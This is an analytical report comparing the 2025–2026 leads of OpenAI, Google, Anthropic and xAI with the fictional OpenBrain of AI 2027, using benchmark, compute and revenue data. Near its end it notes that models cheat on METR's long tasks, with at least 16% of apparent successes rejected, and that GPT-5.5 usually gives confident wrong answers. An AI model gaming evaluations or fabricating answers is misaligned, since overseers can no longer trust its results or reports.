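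OpenAI denied that it had rushed GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the company had spent "many months" on the model and that the code red had helped with the release but did not determine its timing. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) notes that outside testers had used the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports a similar denial and Simo's remark that OpenAI works on several versions at a time.

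These accounts can be reconciled, because OpenAI couldn't have built GPT-5.2 in ten days but could decide when to sell a model it already had. OpenBrain also chooses when to release Agent-1, but it has months of private work in reserve. "Several weeks" before December 11 is roughly when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so OpenAI may have had a comparable model when it lost first place, but there is no sign that it had one far ahead.

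Altman soon played the episode down. He told CNBC on the day GPT-5.2 came out that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared (The Standard, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*). A few days later, he told Kantrowitz (2025) in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* that code reds were "relatively low stakes" and mentioned an earlier one in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. He expected one or two a year "for a long time", according to Windows Central. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that there had been other code reds.

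Both men had an interest in sounding calm, and OpenAI would not have delayed its advertising business without a serious reason. Still, the comparison with DeepSeek fits the scores. R1 never took first place from OpenAI, but it cut OpenAI's lead by almost four months in a day. OpenAI evidently reacts when its lead shrinks suddenly, even if it is still ahead.

### Anthropic and coding

Anthropic never ranked first on the ECI in 2025, but it was often the best or near the best at writing software. The usual test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects on GitHub. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of the year. In its review, the AI Futures Project reported that the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

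The same model, Opus 4.1, looks mediocre on the ECI. It came out on August 5 with a score of 144.44, which put it 2.6 months behind o3-pro. After GPT-5 came out two days later, Opus 4.1 was 4.8 months behind.

Most benchmark scores rise together, so the ECI's single number mostly reflects general capability and can hide a strength like this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed that common factor from the 39 benchmarks then in the index and examined what remained. The main remaining pattern separated Anthropic's models from the rest, which is why it was called "Claudiness". An advantage in a few kinds of task raises a model's ECI a little, but weaker results elsewhere can cancel it.

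The same thing happened in November. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3 Pro and scores three points lower on the ECI, which puts it 2.6 months behind. But on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, Opus 4.5 matched or beat human experts on 59.6% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 53.3%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Kahn. GPT-5.2 then reached 70.9%. On LMArena, Gemini 3 led most categories in December but Opus 4.5 led in coding, according to Bellan.

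Anthropic's advantage was small and did not appear on every test. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on that test, so Anthropic's scores there may overstate its models' ability. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, while Opus 4.5 scored 60. Revenue is better evidence of Anthropic's advantage. Palazzolo wrote that Anthropic, which specialized in coding, seemed likely to earn more than OpenAI in 2025 from selling developers and businesses direct access to its models.

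In late 2025, Anthropic had at least as good a claim as OpenAI to having the public models most useful for speeding up AI research.

### Was OpenAI an OpenBrain?

The case that OpenAI held a lead like OpenBrain's is stronger than its peak margin of 2.9 months suggests. When GPT-5 came out, it was 3.6 months ahead of Google's best model and 4.8 months ahead of Anthropic's, and only Grok 4 was less than three months behind. OpenAI's rivals had also been improving more slowly than the conversion from points to months assumes. At OpenAI's pace between o3 and GPT-5 Pro, the October margin of 3.4 points would take six months to cover, which is in the middle of AI 2027's range. In early November, someone looking at public models could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was several months ahead and that nobody was gaining on it.

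Two weeks later that would have looked like a mistake. The slow pace did not last, so it was a poor guide to how long rivals would need to catch up, and Google overtook OpenAI with a single release. OpenAI also lacked a clear lead in coding. In mid-2025 it was the front-runner, with a general lead of about two months that rose to almost three in the autumn, but on balance it did not hold the kind of lead that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project's estimate of zero to two months is a little low for August to mid-November, but it fits the end of the year well, when OpenAI's lead was under two months even with GPT-5.2 Pro.

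The October memo is the strongest evidence against comparing OpenAI to OpenBrain. OpenBrain is further ahead than it appears to the public, whereas OpenAI's lead in the autumn of 2025 was probably smaller than it appeared, because Google was about to release something better. OpenAI's own staff had heard about the coming release.

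## xAI's Grok models and the role of computing power

Four months before Google took first place from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro, Elon Musk's xAI nearly did the same with Grok 4. xAI had started only in 2023, but it had already built Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) near Memphis, Tennessee. *AI 2027* introduces OpenBrain as a company "building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen", while its rivals pour money into their own in the hope of keeping pace. If computing power on that scale were enough to produce a lead, xAI ought to have had a good chance of one. (SpaceX later bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI.)

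### Did Grok 4 take first place?

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, calling it "the most intelligent model in the world" in the first line of its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025). In a livestream that night, Musk and his researchers had it solve an advanced math problem and pick the most likely winner of the following year's World Series, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

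Some benchmark results supported the claim. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, compared with 8.6% for its closest competitor, Claude Opus 4. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, Grok 4 ended with more than twice as much money as Opus 4. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that works on several hypotheses at once, was the first model to pass 50% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

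Those were xAI's own figures, but Grok 4 also did fairly well in outside tests. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Artificial Analysis found that it beat o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 on difficult science questions, competition math and one coding benchmark. It only tied with Opus 4 on a broad knowledge test, and on two other coding tests it came behind OpenAI's small o4-mini and finished fourth.

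Grok 4 did not quite lead on the ECI. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, it is half a month behind o3-pro, a gap much smaller than the error range of either score.

Those data have no score for Grok 4 Heavy, which would be the fairer comparison with o3-pro because both use extra computing power on each question. Heavy needed to beat the ordinary Grok 4 by only 0.6 points to take first place. Of the five OpenAI Pro models that can be compared with a standard version, three beat it by more than that. So xAI may well have had the best public model for four weeks, until GPT-5 came out on August 7. But even a gain of three points, the largest of the five, would have given Heavy a lead of only about two months.

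### The gap in 2026

xAI did not get that close again. The table shows how far each of its main models was behind the best public model on the day it came out.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Leader that day | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 146.91 | o3-pro, 147.51 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026 | 152.09 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | 4.13 | 3.5 |
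| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 17, 2026 | 149.16 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | 9.39 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | 153.90 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 8.58 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 156.15 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 6.33 | 5.4 |

Gaps measured on release days understate how far behind a company usually is. On the day before Grok 4.5 came out, xAI's best model on the index was still Grok 4.20, which was 8.9 months behind the frontier. Grok 4.3 Beta had scored lower than its predecessor. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, xAI gained 9.2 points in 13 months, or about 8.5 a year, while the frontier gained about 14 a year. For most of 2026, xAI was three to nine months behind, the same range AI 2027 gave for OpenBrain's competitors.

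Other rankings placed Grok 4.6 higher. The headline of iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) puts it level with an OpenAI model that scores 4.9 points higher on the ECI, a gap of more than four months.

By September the company was making a smaller claim. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the model as "highly competitive in its class" and compares it with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven tests. Grok 4.7 came first on two, electrical engineering and legal work. Fable 5.1 won four, including a test of long tasks at a computer's command line by 58% to 38%. Grok's clearest advantage was its price of $2 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads), a fifth of Fable 5.1's.

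When asked in November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He expected Grok 5 to beat it, perhaps in two or three months. A year earlier he had promised that Grok 5 would be the world's smartest AI on every measure. xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased in early December.

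### What went into Grok 4

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. In the data for its July 2026 study, Epoch AI lists about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly an eighth as much. Yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 3.1 points higher, equivalent to 2.6 months of progress.

Epoch AI labels both estimates "Speculative". If it had overestimated Grok 4 by a factor of two and underestimated GPT-5 by the same factor, Grok 4 would still have used almost twice as much computing power as GPT-5. Errors of a factor of three in the same directions would mean that GPT-5 used more.

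Some Chinese models support the same conclusion, and the estimates of their training compute are better, with Epoch AI labeling them "Likely". Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 16 days after Grok 4 that used about a hundredth of the training FLOP and was less than two months behind Grok 4 on the ECI. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of Grok 4 with even less training FLOP. Small models can learn from the output of larger ones, so these cases may understate the computing power needed to reach that level for the first time.

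OpenAI's own models are another example. The AI Futures Project's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. But GPT-4.5 scores 137.63 on the ECI, five points below OpenAI's o1, released two months before it. OpenAI had trained o1, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering, and in this case the training method mattered more than the size of the run.

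xAI described several of the other ingredients when it launched Grok 4. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. xAI used it "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the computing power of its earlier efforts. If that phrase is literally true, about half of Grok 4's training FLOP went into practice on problems with checkable answers. This may be why the model did so well in math and science without leading everywhere.

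xAI also broadened its training data for Grok 4. It had previously trained its models mostly on math and coding problems with checkable answers, and it now collected such problems in many more subjects. It also reported making its training six times more efficient through better algorithms and infrastructure. A sixfold efficiency advantage over a rival would nearly cancel out an eightfold disadvantage in FLOP.

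A company can also use more computing power when the model answers, as xAI did with Grok 4 Heavy. Training FLOP do not include the computing power used for answering.

They also leave out the experiments that come before the final run. Epoch AI says in a note to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. OpenAI could therefore have used less computing power than xAI on the finished model and far more on working out how to train it. A fair test of AI 2027's premise also has to compare the companies' total computing power.

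### Who has the most computing power?

The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) of the computing power each developer used for research and for serving customers combined. *AI Chip Users* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 GPU. The last column divides the 2025 medians by 16 million H100-equivalents, the world total in operation according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

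| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Share of world total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
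| xAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

xAI was never first by this measure. It had about half as much as OpenAI six months before Grok 4 came out, and about a third as much at the end of 2025. What it had was an unusually large share of its chips in one place, which suits a single big training run.

Total computing power predicts the companies' positions much better than training FLOP does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the best public model on the ECI, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is also their order in the table. Meta, the exception, had more computing power than xAI, but its best public model on the index, Llama 4 Maverick, was 22 points behind the leader. Anthropic also broke the pattern by taking first place in June 2026, probably with less computing power than OpenAI.

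The quality of these estimates varies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the OpenAI figure comes from the company's own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of power, and an alternative calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's computing power goes to its AI developers. xAI's total is among the most certain, because SpaceX is a public company and has disclosed many of the details. (The documentation puts it slightly higher, at 635,000.)

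### Comparison with OpenBrain

In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-0, its public model of late 2025, with 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and 15 times its estimate for GPT-5. OpenBrain can then use its new datacenters to train a successor with 10²⁸ FLOP.

The AI Futures Project found in its review that growth in computing power was mostly on pace with the scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It stressed that its uncertainty about that run was extremely wide. A rough calculation suggests that a lack of chips was not the obstacle. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. An H100 can do up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If training achieved 30% of that peak, a run the size of Agent-0's would take

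$$\frac{10^{27}}{870{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 22 days. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take over seven months. Real runs would be slower, because OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites and training often needs more precise arithmetic. Still, OpenAI could probably have trained something the size of Agent-0 by early 2026 if it had thought that the best use of its chips.

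In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027. No real developer was close to that share at the end of 2025, and none was clearly ahead of the others. OpenAI's estimated advantage over Google DeepMind was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for either company. The *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's background papers, projected that the largest two or three companies would each have 15 to 20% by the end of 2027. OpenBrain's lead in the scenario therefore has to come from something other than its share of the world's chips.

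Google owns an unusually large share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts its holdings at about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. But around half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic. Google DeepMind probably used a little under half of the computing power Google had running.

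Two companies reached OpenBrain's level of spending on computing in 2026, which AI 2027 put at $40 billion for the year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Could computing power still decide the race?

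A defender of the scenario could say the test has come too early. Nobody is known to have trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, so we do not know what a company would gain by doing so first. Computing power may also matter more once AI systems do much of the research, because those systems would need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Grok 5 may provide some evidence. Musk has said that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smaller is twice the size of the model underlying Grok 4.

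A company with several times the computing power of any rival would probably pull ahead eventually if it kept that advantage, but keeping it is hard because rivals can rent chips. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 4, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's securities filings, reports a total of about 325,000 GPUs. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 from October. Epoch AI estimates that xAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. Even so, xAI was further behind than before. Anthropic owned very little hardware but could afford to rent xAI's because customers were paying for its models.

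## OpenAI and Anthropic from February to May 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Because both came out on the same day, neither company had a few extra weeks to work on its model. The two companies were close to level. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.22 on the ECI and Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, a gap of 1.1 months. In the scores behind Epoch AI's July study, the gap is only 0.3 points, or about eight days.

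Eleven weeks later, OpenAI was five months ahead on the same index. That was the largest lead any company had between the publication of *AI 2027* and September 2026, and it is the best evidence that a real company held a lead like OpenBrain's.

### Five months ahead

The table shows OpenAI's lead after each release that changed it. The last column leaves out the expensive Pro versions of OpenAI's models.

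| From | OpenAI's best | Best rival | Gap in months | Gap without Pro versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | Claude Opus 4.6, 154.98 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | Claude Opus 4.6, 154.98 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| April 16 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.93 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.93 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | Claude Opus 4.8, 157.73 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

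Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on February 19, is missing because it scored 154.61, just below Opus 4.6.

On April 23 the field looked much like the one in AI 2027. Anthropic was 5.0 months behind OpenAI, Google 6.1, Meta 7.8 and xAI 8.2, all within the scenario's range of three to nine months. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was 9.2 months behind, slightly outside that range.

This gap is too large to dismiss as measurement error. In the September data, the 90% ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (158.95 to 164.88) and Opus 4.7 (154.11 to 157.74) do not overlap. In the July data, the ranges overlap and the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.3 months. But the July ranges seem to include errors that would move every model together, since even GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, has a range of 147 to 156. Such errors do not affect the distance between two models, so the September ranges are the better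 guide here.

More seriously, the lead depends on the Pro version. With the ordinary GPT-5.5, at 158.67, the margin over Opus 4.7 falls from five months to a little over two, and the error ranges overlap again. OpenAI also published less evidence for Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a new class of intelligence*, the company gave Pro results for only three of nine tests, and two of those three were sets of hard math problems.

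The ordinary models also show where the lead came from. Between February 5 and April 23, OpenAI's best ordinary model improved by 2.5 points, slightly less than the frontier's usual gain over 11 weeks. Anthropic's best public model improved by less than one point. So OpenAI's lead grew partly because it sold a more expensive version and partly because Anthropic's public models had almost stopped improving. (In April Anthropic was also holding back a stronger model, Claude Mythos.)

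Opus 4.8 reduced the five-month margin after five weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then passed GPT-5.5 Pro on June 9, or roughly matched it according to the July scores, for a catch-up time of 47 days. As with Google in November 2025, a single release erased a gap that should have taken months to close.

Between February 5 and June 9, OpenAI's lead averaged 3.1 months with the Pro versions and 1.4 months without them. The first figure is just inside AI 2027's range, and the second is within the zero to two months that the AI Futures Project had estimated for 2025.

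### Anthropic's lead on METR's tasks

METR's time horizons put a different developer in the lead for the same period. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
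| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

At 50% reliability, Opus 4.6 could handle tasks about twice as long as any of the others. METR's current estimate is that time horizons double every 129 days, which lets us convert its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro into time:

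$$129 \times \log_2\left(\frac{12.0}{6.4}\right) \approx 117 \text{ days}$$

That is almost four months. By the same calculation, Opus 4.6 was four and a half months ahead of GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 came out a month later and scores 1.5 points higher on the ECI. GPT-5.4 did no better on METR's tasks than GPT-5.2 had three months earlier.

This lead is much less certain than OpenAI's lead on the ECI. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly, which is why the top of its range is over 60 hours. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone from METR agreed that the model's true 50% horizon was beyond what the task set could measure accurately. The same person argued that differences between models are "generally significant" even when their ranges overlap, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and every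 model attempts the same ones.

That defense is reasonable in general, but it is weaker for Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that removing them makes little difference to most models' horizons. But it lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon stayed the same, Anthropic's lead would fall from four months to about three weeks.

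The drop comes from Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. The model may have had an unfair advantage on public material, or it may have been unusually good at this work. If it was unusually good, removing the tasks would hide the ability that matters most in AI 2027. The 40% figure is consistent with both explanations.

Google leads at 80% reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80% horizon of 90 minutes puts it about a month and a half ahead of Opus 4.6 and three months ahead of GPT-5.4, if the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. The ranges are again wide. Each model's two horizons come from one curve, fitted to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model that fails some easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which lowers its 80% horizon and raises its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, compared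 with four times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6's curve is therefore unusually flat, which may explain some of its lead at 50%. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR has no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so its data cannot show whether OpenAI overtook Anthropic in April. This gap covers the weeks when OpenAI's lead on the ECI was largest. METR also warns that its task set cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

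### Three companies tied

First place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed hands repeatedly, by small margins. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Opus 4.6 took the lead in February, but Artificial Analysis did not yet have a result for GPT-5.3 Codex. A month later, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reported that GPT-5.4 had almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

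Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) then reported the closest result in the index's history. On April 17, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 57.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 56.8. Artificial Analysis estimates its margin of error at one point either way and advised readers to treat the result as a tie.

GPT-5.5 broke the tie six days later with a score of 60, three points ahead of both rivals, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). On May 28 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 4.8 first with 61.4, 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5.

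These gaps are hard to express in months, but Anthropic's own progress gives a rough scale: it gained about eight points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, or a little over two a month. At that rate, GPT-5.5 led by about six weeks in April, and Opus 4.8 led by two to three weeks in May. The April figure is for the ordinary GPT-5.5, so the comparable ECI figure is that model's lead of 2.3 months. On both indexes, OpenAI moved ahead on April 23, and its lead was under three months if the Pro version is excluded.

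### Different leaders for different work

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tied on the average in April, but their results on individual tests differed widely. Google was ahead on tests of factual knowledge and science questions. OpenAI led on long command-line coding tasks and research-level physics. Anthropic led on GDPval-AA, in which models use a computer and the web to do tasks from 44 occupations. Weighting the tests differently would have changed which company came first.

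Even a lead in one type of work did not last long. GDPval-AA uses chess-style ratings, as LMArena does, so a difference in rating can be converted into an expected share of wins:

- On April 17, Opus 4.7 was 79 points ahead of GPT-5.4, enough to win about 61% of comparisons.
- On April 23, GPT-5.5 was about 30 points ahead of Opus 4.7, or 54%.
- On May 28, Opus 4.8 was 121 points ahead of GPT-5.5, or 67%.

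First place went to OpenAI and then back to Anthropic within six weeks. In June, Opus 4.8 still scored well above GPT-5.5 on a revised version of the test, which Artificial Analysis (2026) rescaled against human performance.

Software engineering is the specialty that matters most to the scenario. Anthropic had a real advantage there, but the tests show it less clearly than the company's reputation would suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's scores in those subjects with its general score. In most generations, including the recent ones, Claude models did better in software engineering than their general scores predicted. They did worse in math, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. The general ECI therefore understates how close Anthropic was to OpenAI in software. Anthropic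 was not necessarily ahead, however, because a model can exceed its own general score and still be worse than a rival with a much higher one. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the command-line test, OpenAI was ahead both before and after it released GPT-5.5.

### Claude Code and Codex

Sales give stronger support to Anthropic's claim to lead in coding. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files, run commands and test its own work. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that by early February it was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. (This is annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

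By spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published a week after GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic had hoped to reach $30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early. Axios, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, also reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue and user targets a few months before.

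Axios also reported that OpenAI's rival product, Codex, had "rapidly closed the gap" with Claude Code. It gave no revenue, number of users or starting date for Codex, so it is hard to tell how large the gap had been or how quickly it closed. The timing is consistent with the benchmarks, since GPT-5.5 had just taken first place on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, though a week is little time for a new model to change what businesses buy.

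Revenue is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because it also depends on price, marketing and how early a product came out. Still, business customers had reasons to choose carefully, and several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. If Claude Code had been clearly worse than Codex for most of the spring, Anthropic would probably have had trouble growing so fast.

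One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant company would be the greater worry. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain in that position, but in the spring of 2026 many customers and investors were backing several companies.

### Who was the leader?

In mid-April, which company led depended on the measure. OpenAI led on the ECI by two months. Anthropic had the longest 50% time horizon and the most business revenue, Google had the longest 80% time horizon, and all three tied on the Artificial Analysis index. The race was not simply a tie, because some of these leads were several months long and favored different companies. We would expect this from companies with different strengths and measures with large errors.

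The leader was clearer from April 23 to May 28, when OpenAI ranked first on the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index, GDPval-AA and the main command-line test, and METR had no figures that could contradict those results. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reported that GPT-5.5 trailed its competitors in evaluations based on people's preferences, and Anthropic still had the stronger coding business. Even so, no company came closer to being best at everything in the first half of 2026. A fair estimate of OpenAI's public lead is two to five months, depending on whether one counts the Pro version. On most of these measures its lead lasted five weeks, compared with two years for OpenBrain's in AI 2027.

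AI 2027 puts the most weight on how much AI helps with AI research, which general indexes measure only indirectly. A high ECI can reflect ability in math or factual knowledge that would do little to speed up experiments. METR's tasks, some of which involve machine learning, are a more direct measure. Kokotajlo considers METR's trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

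Anthropic's Opus 4.6 changed his forecasts even though it did not lead the ECI. He had assumed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years before a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In April 2026 he lowered this requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with faster growth in time horizons and other evidence, this moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the September ECI data, Opus 4.6 is slightly behind even GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released two months before Opus 4.6.

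FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on AI 2027's timeline forecast, also put Anthropic first on this question. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written before Opus 4.6 came out, ranked five developers on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of their own research. Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because it gave more weight to talent and research automation and thought Claude Code was already making Anthropic's staff more productive. It was unsure how much Codex was helping OpenAI. The rankings were judgments, and FutureSearch did not measure how much faster either company was working.

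METR's tasks are also a limited guide to this. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas researchers often have to decide what to try and whether a result means anything. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A model that confidently makes things up could also waste a researcher's time. GPT-5.5 knew more than any other model on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7, which means that when it did not know an answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of saying so.

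The most direct measure would be each company's own AI R&D progress multiplier, the figure AI 2027 gives for OpenBrain. OpenAI gave one example of AI helping with its R&D, saying that GPT-5.5 had improved the systems that run it and made them generate text faster. The Natural20 newsletter *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* noted that OpenAI had not previously described using model-written changes this way. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Faster text generation frees computing power for other work, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research was going or whether Anthropic's was going faster still.

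## Claude Mythos, a model held back from the public

Among released models, OpenAI led by five months in late April 2026, but Anthropic already had a model much stronger than the ones it was selling. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. No other event since *AI 2027* was published has so closely resembled OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-2 private.

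Anthropic shared the model with selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

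By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, the results are also evidence about who was ahead in AI more broadly.

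### Test results

Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* lists scores of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. On CyberGym, which uses about 1,500 known flaws from real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best released model, scored 66.6%. Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which cuts the gap almost in half.

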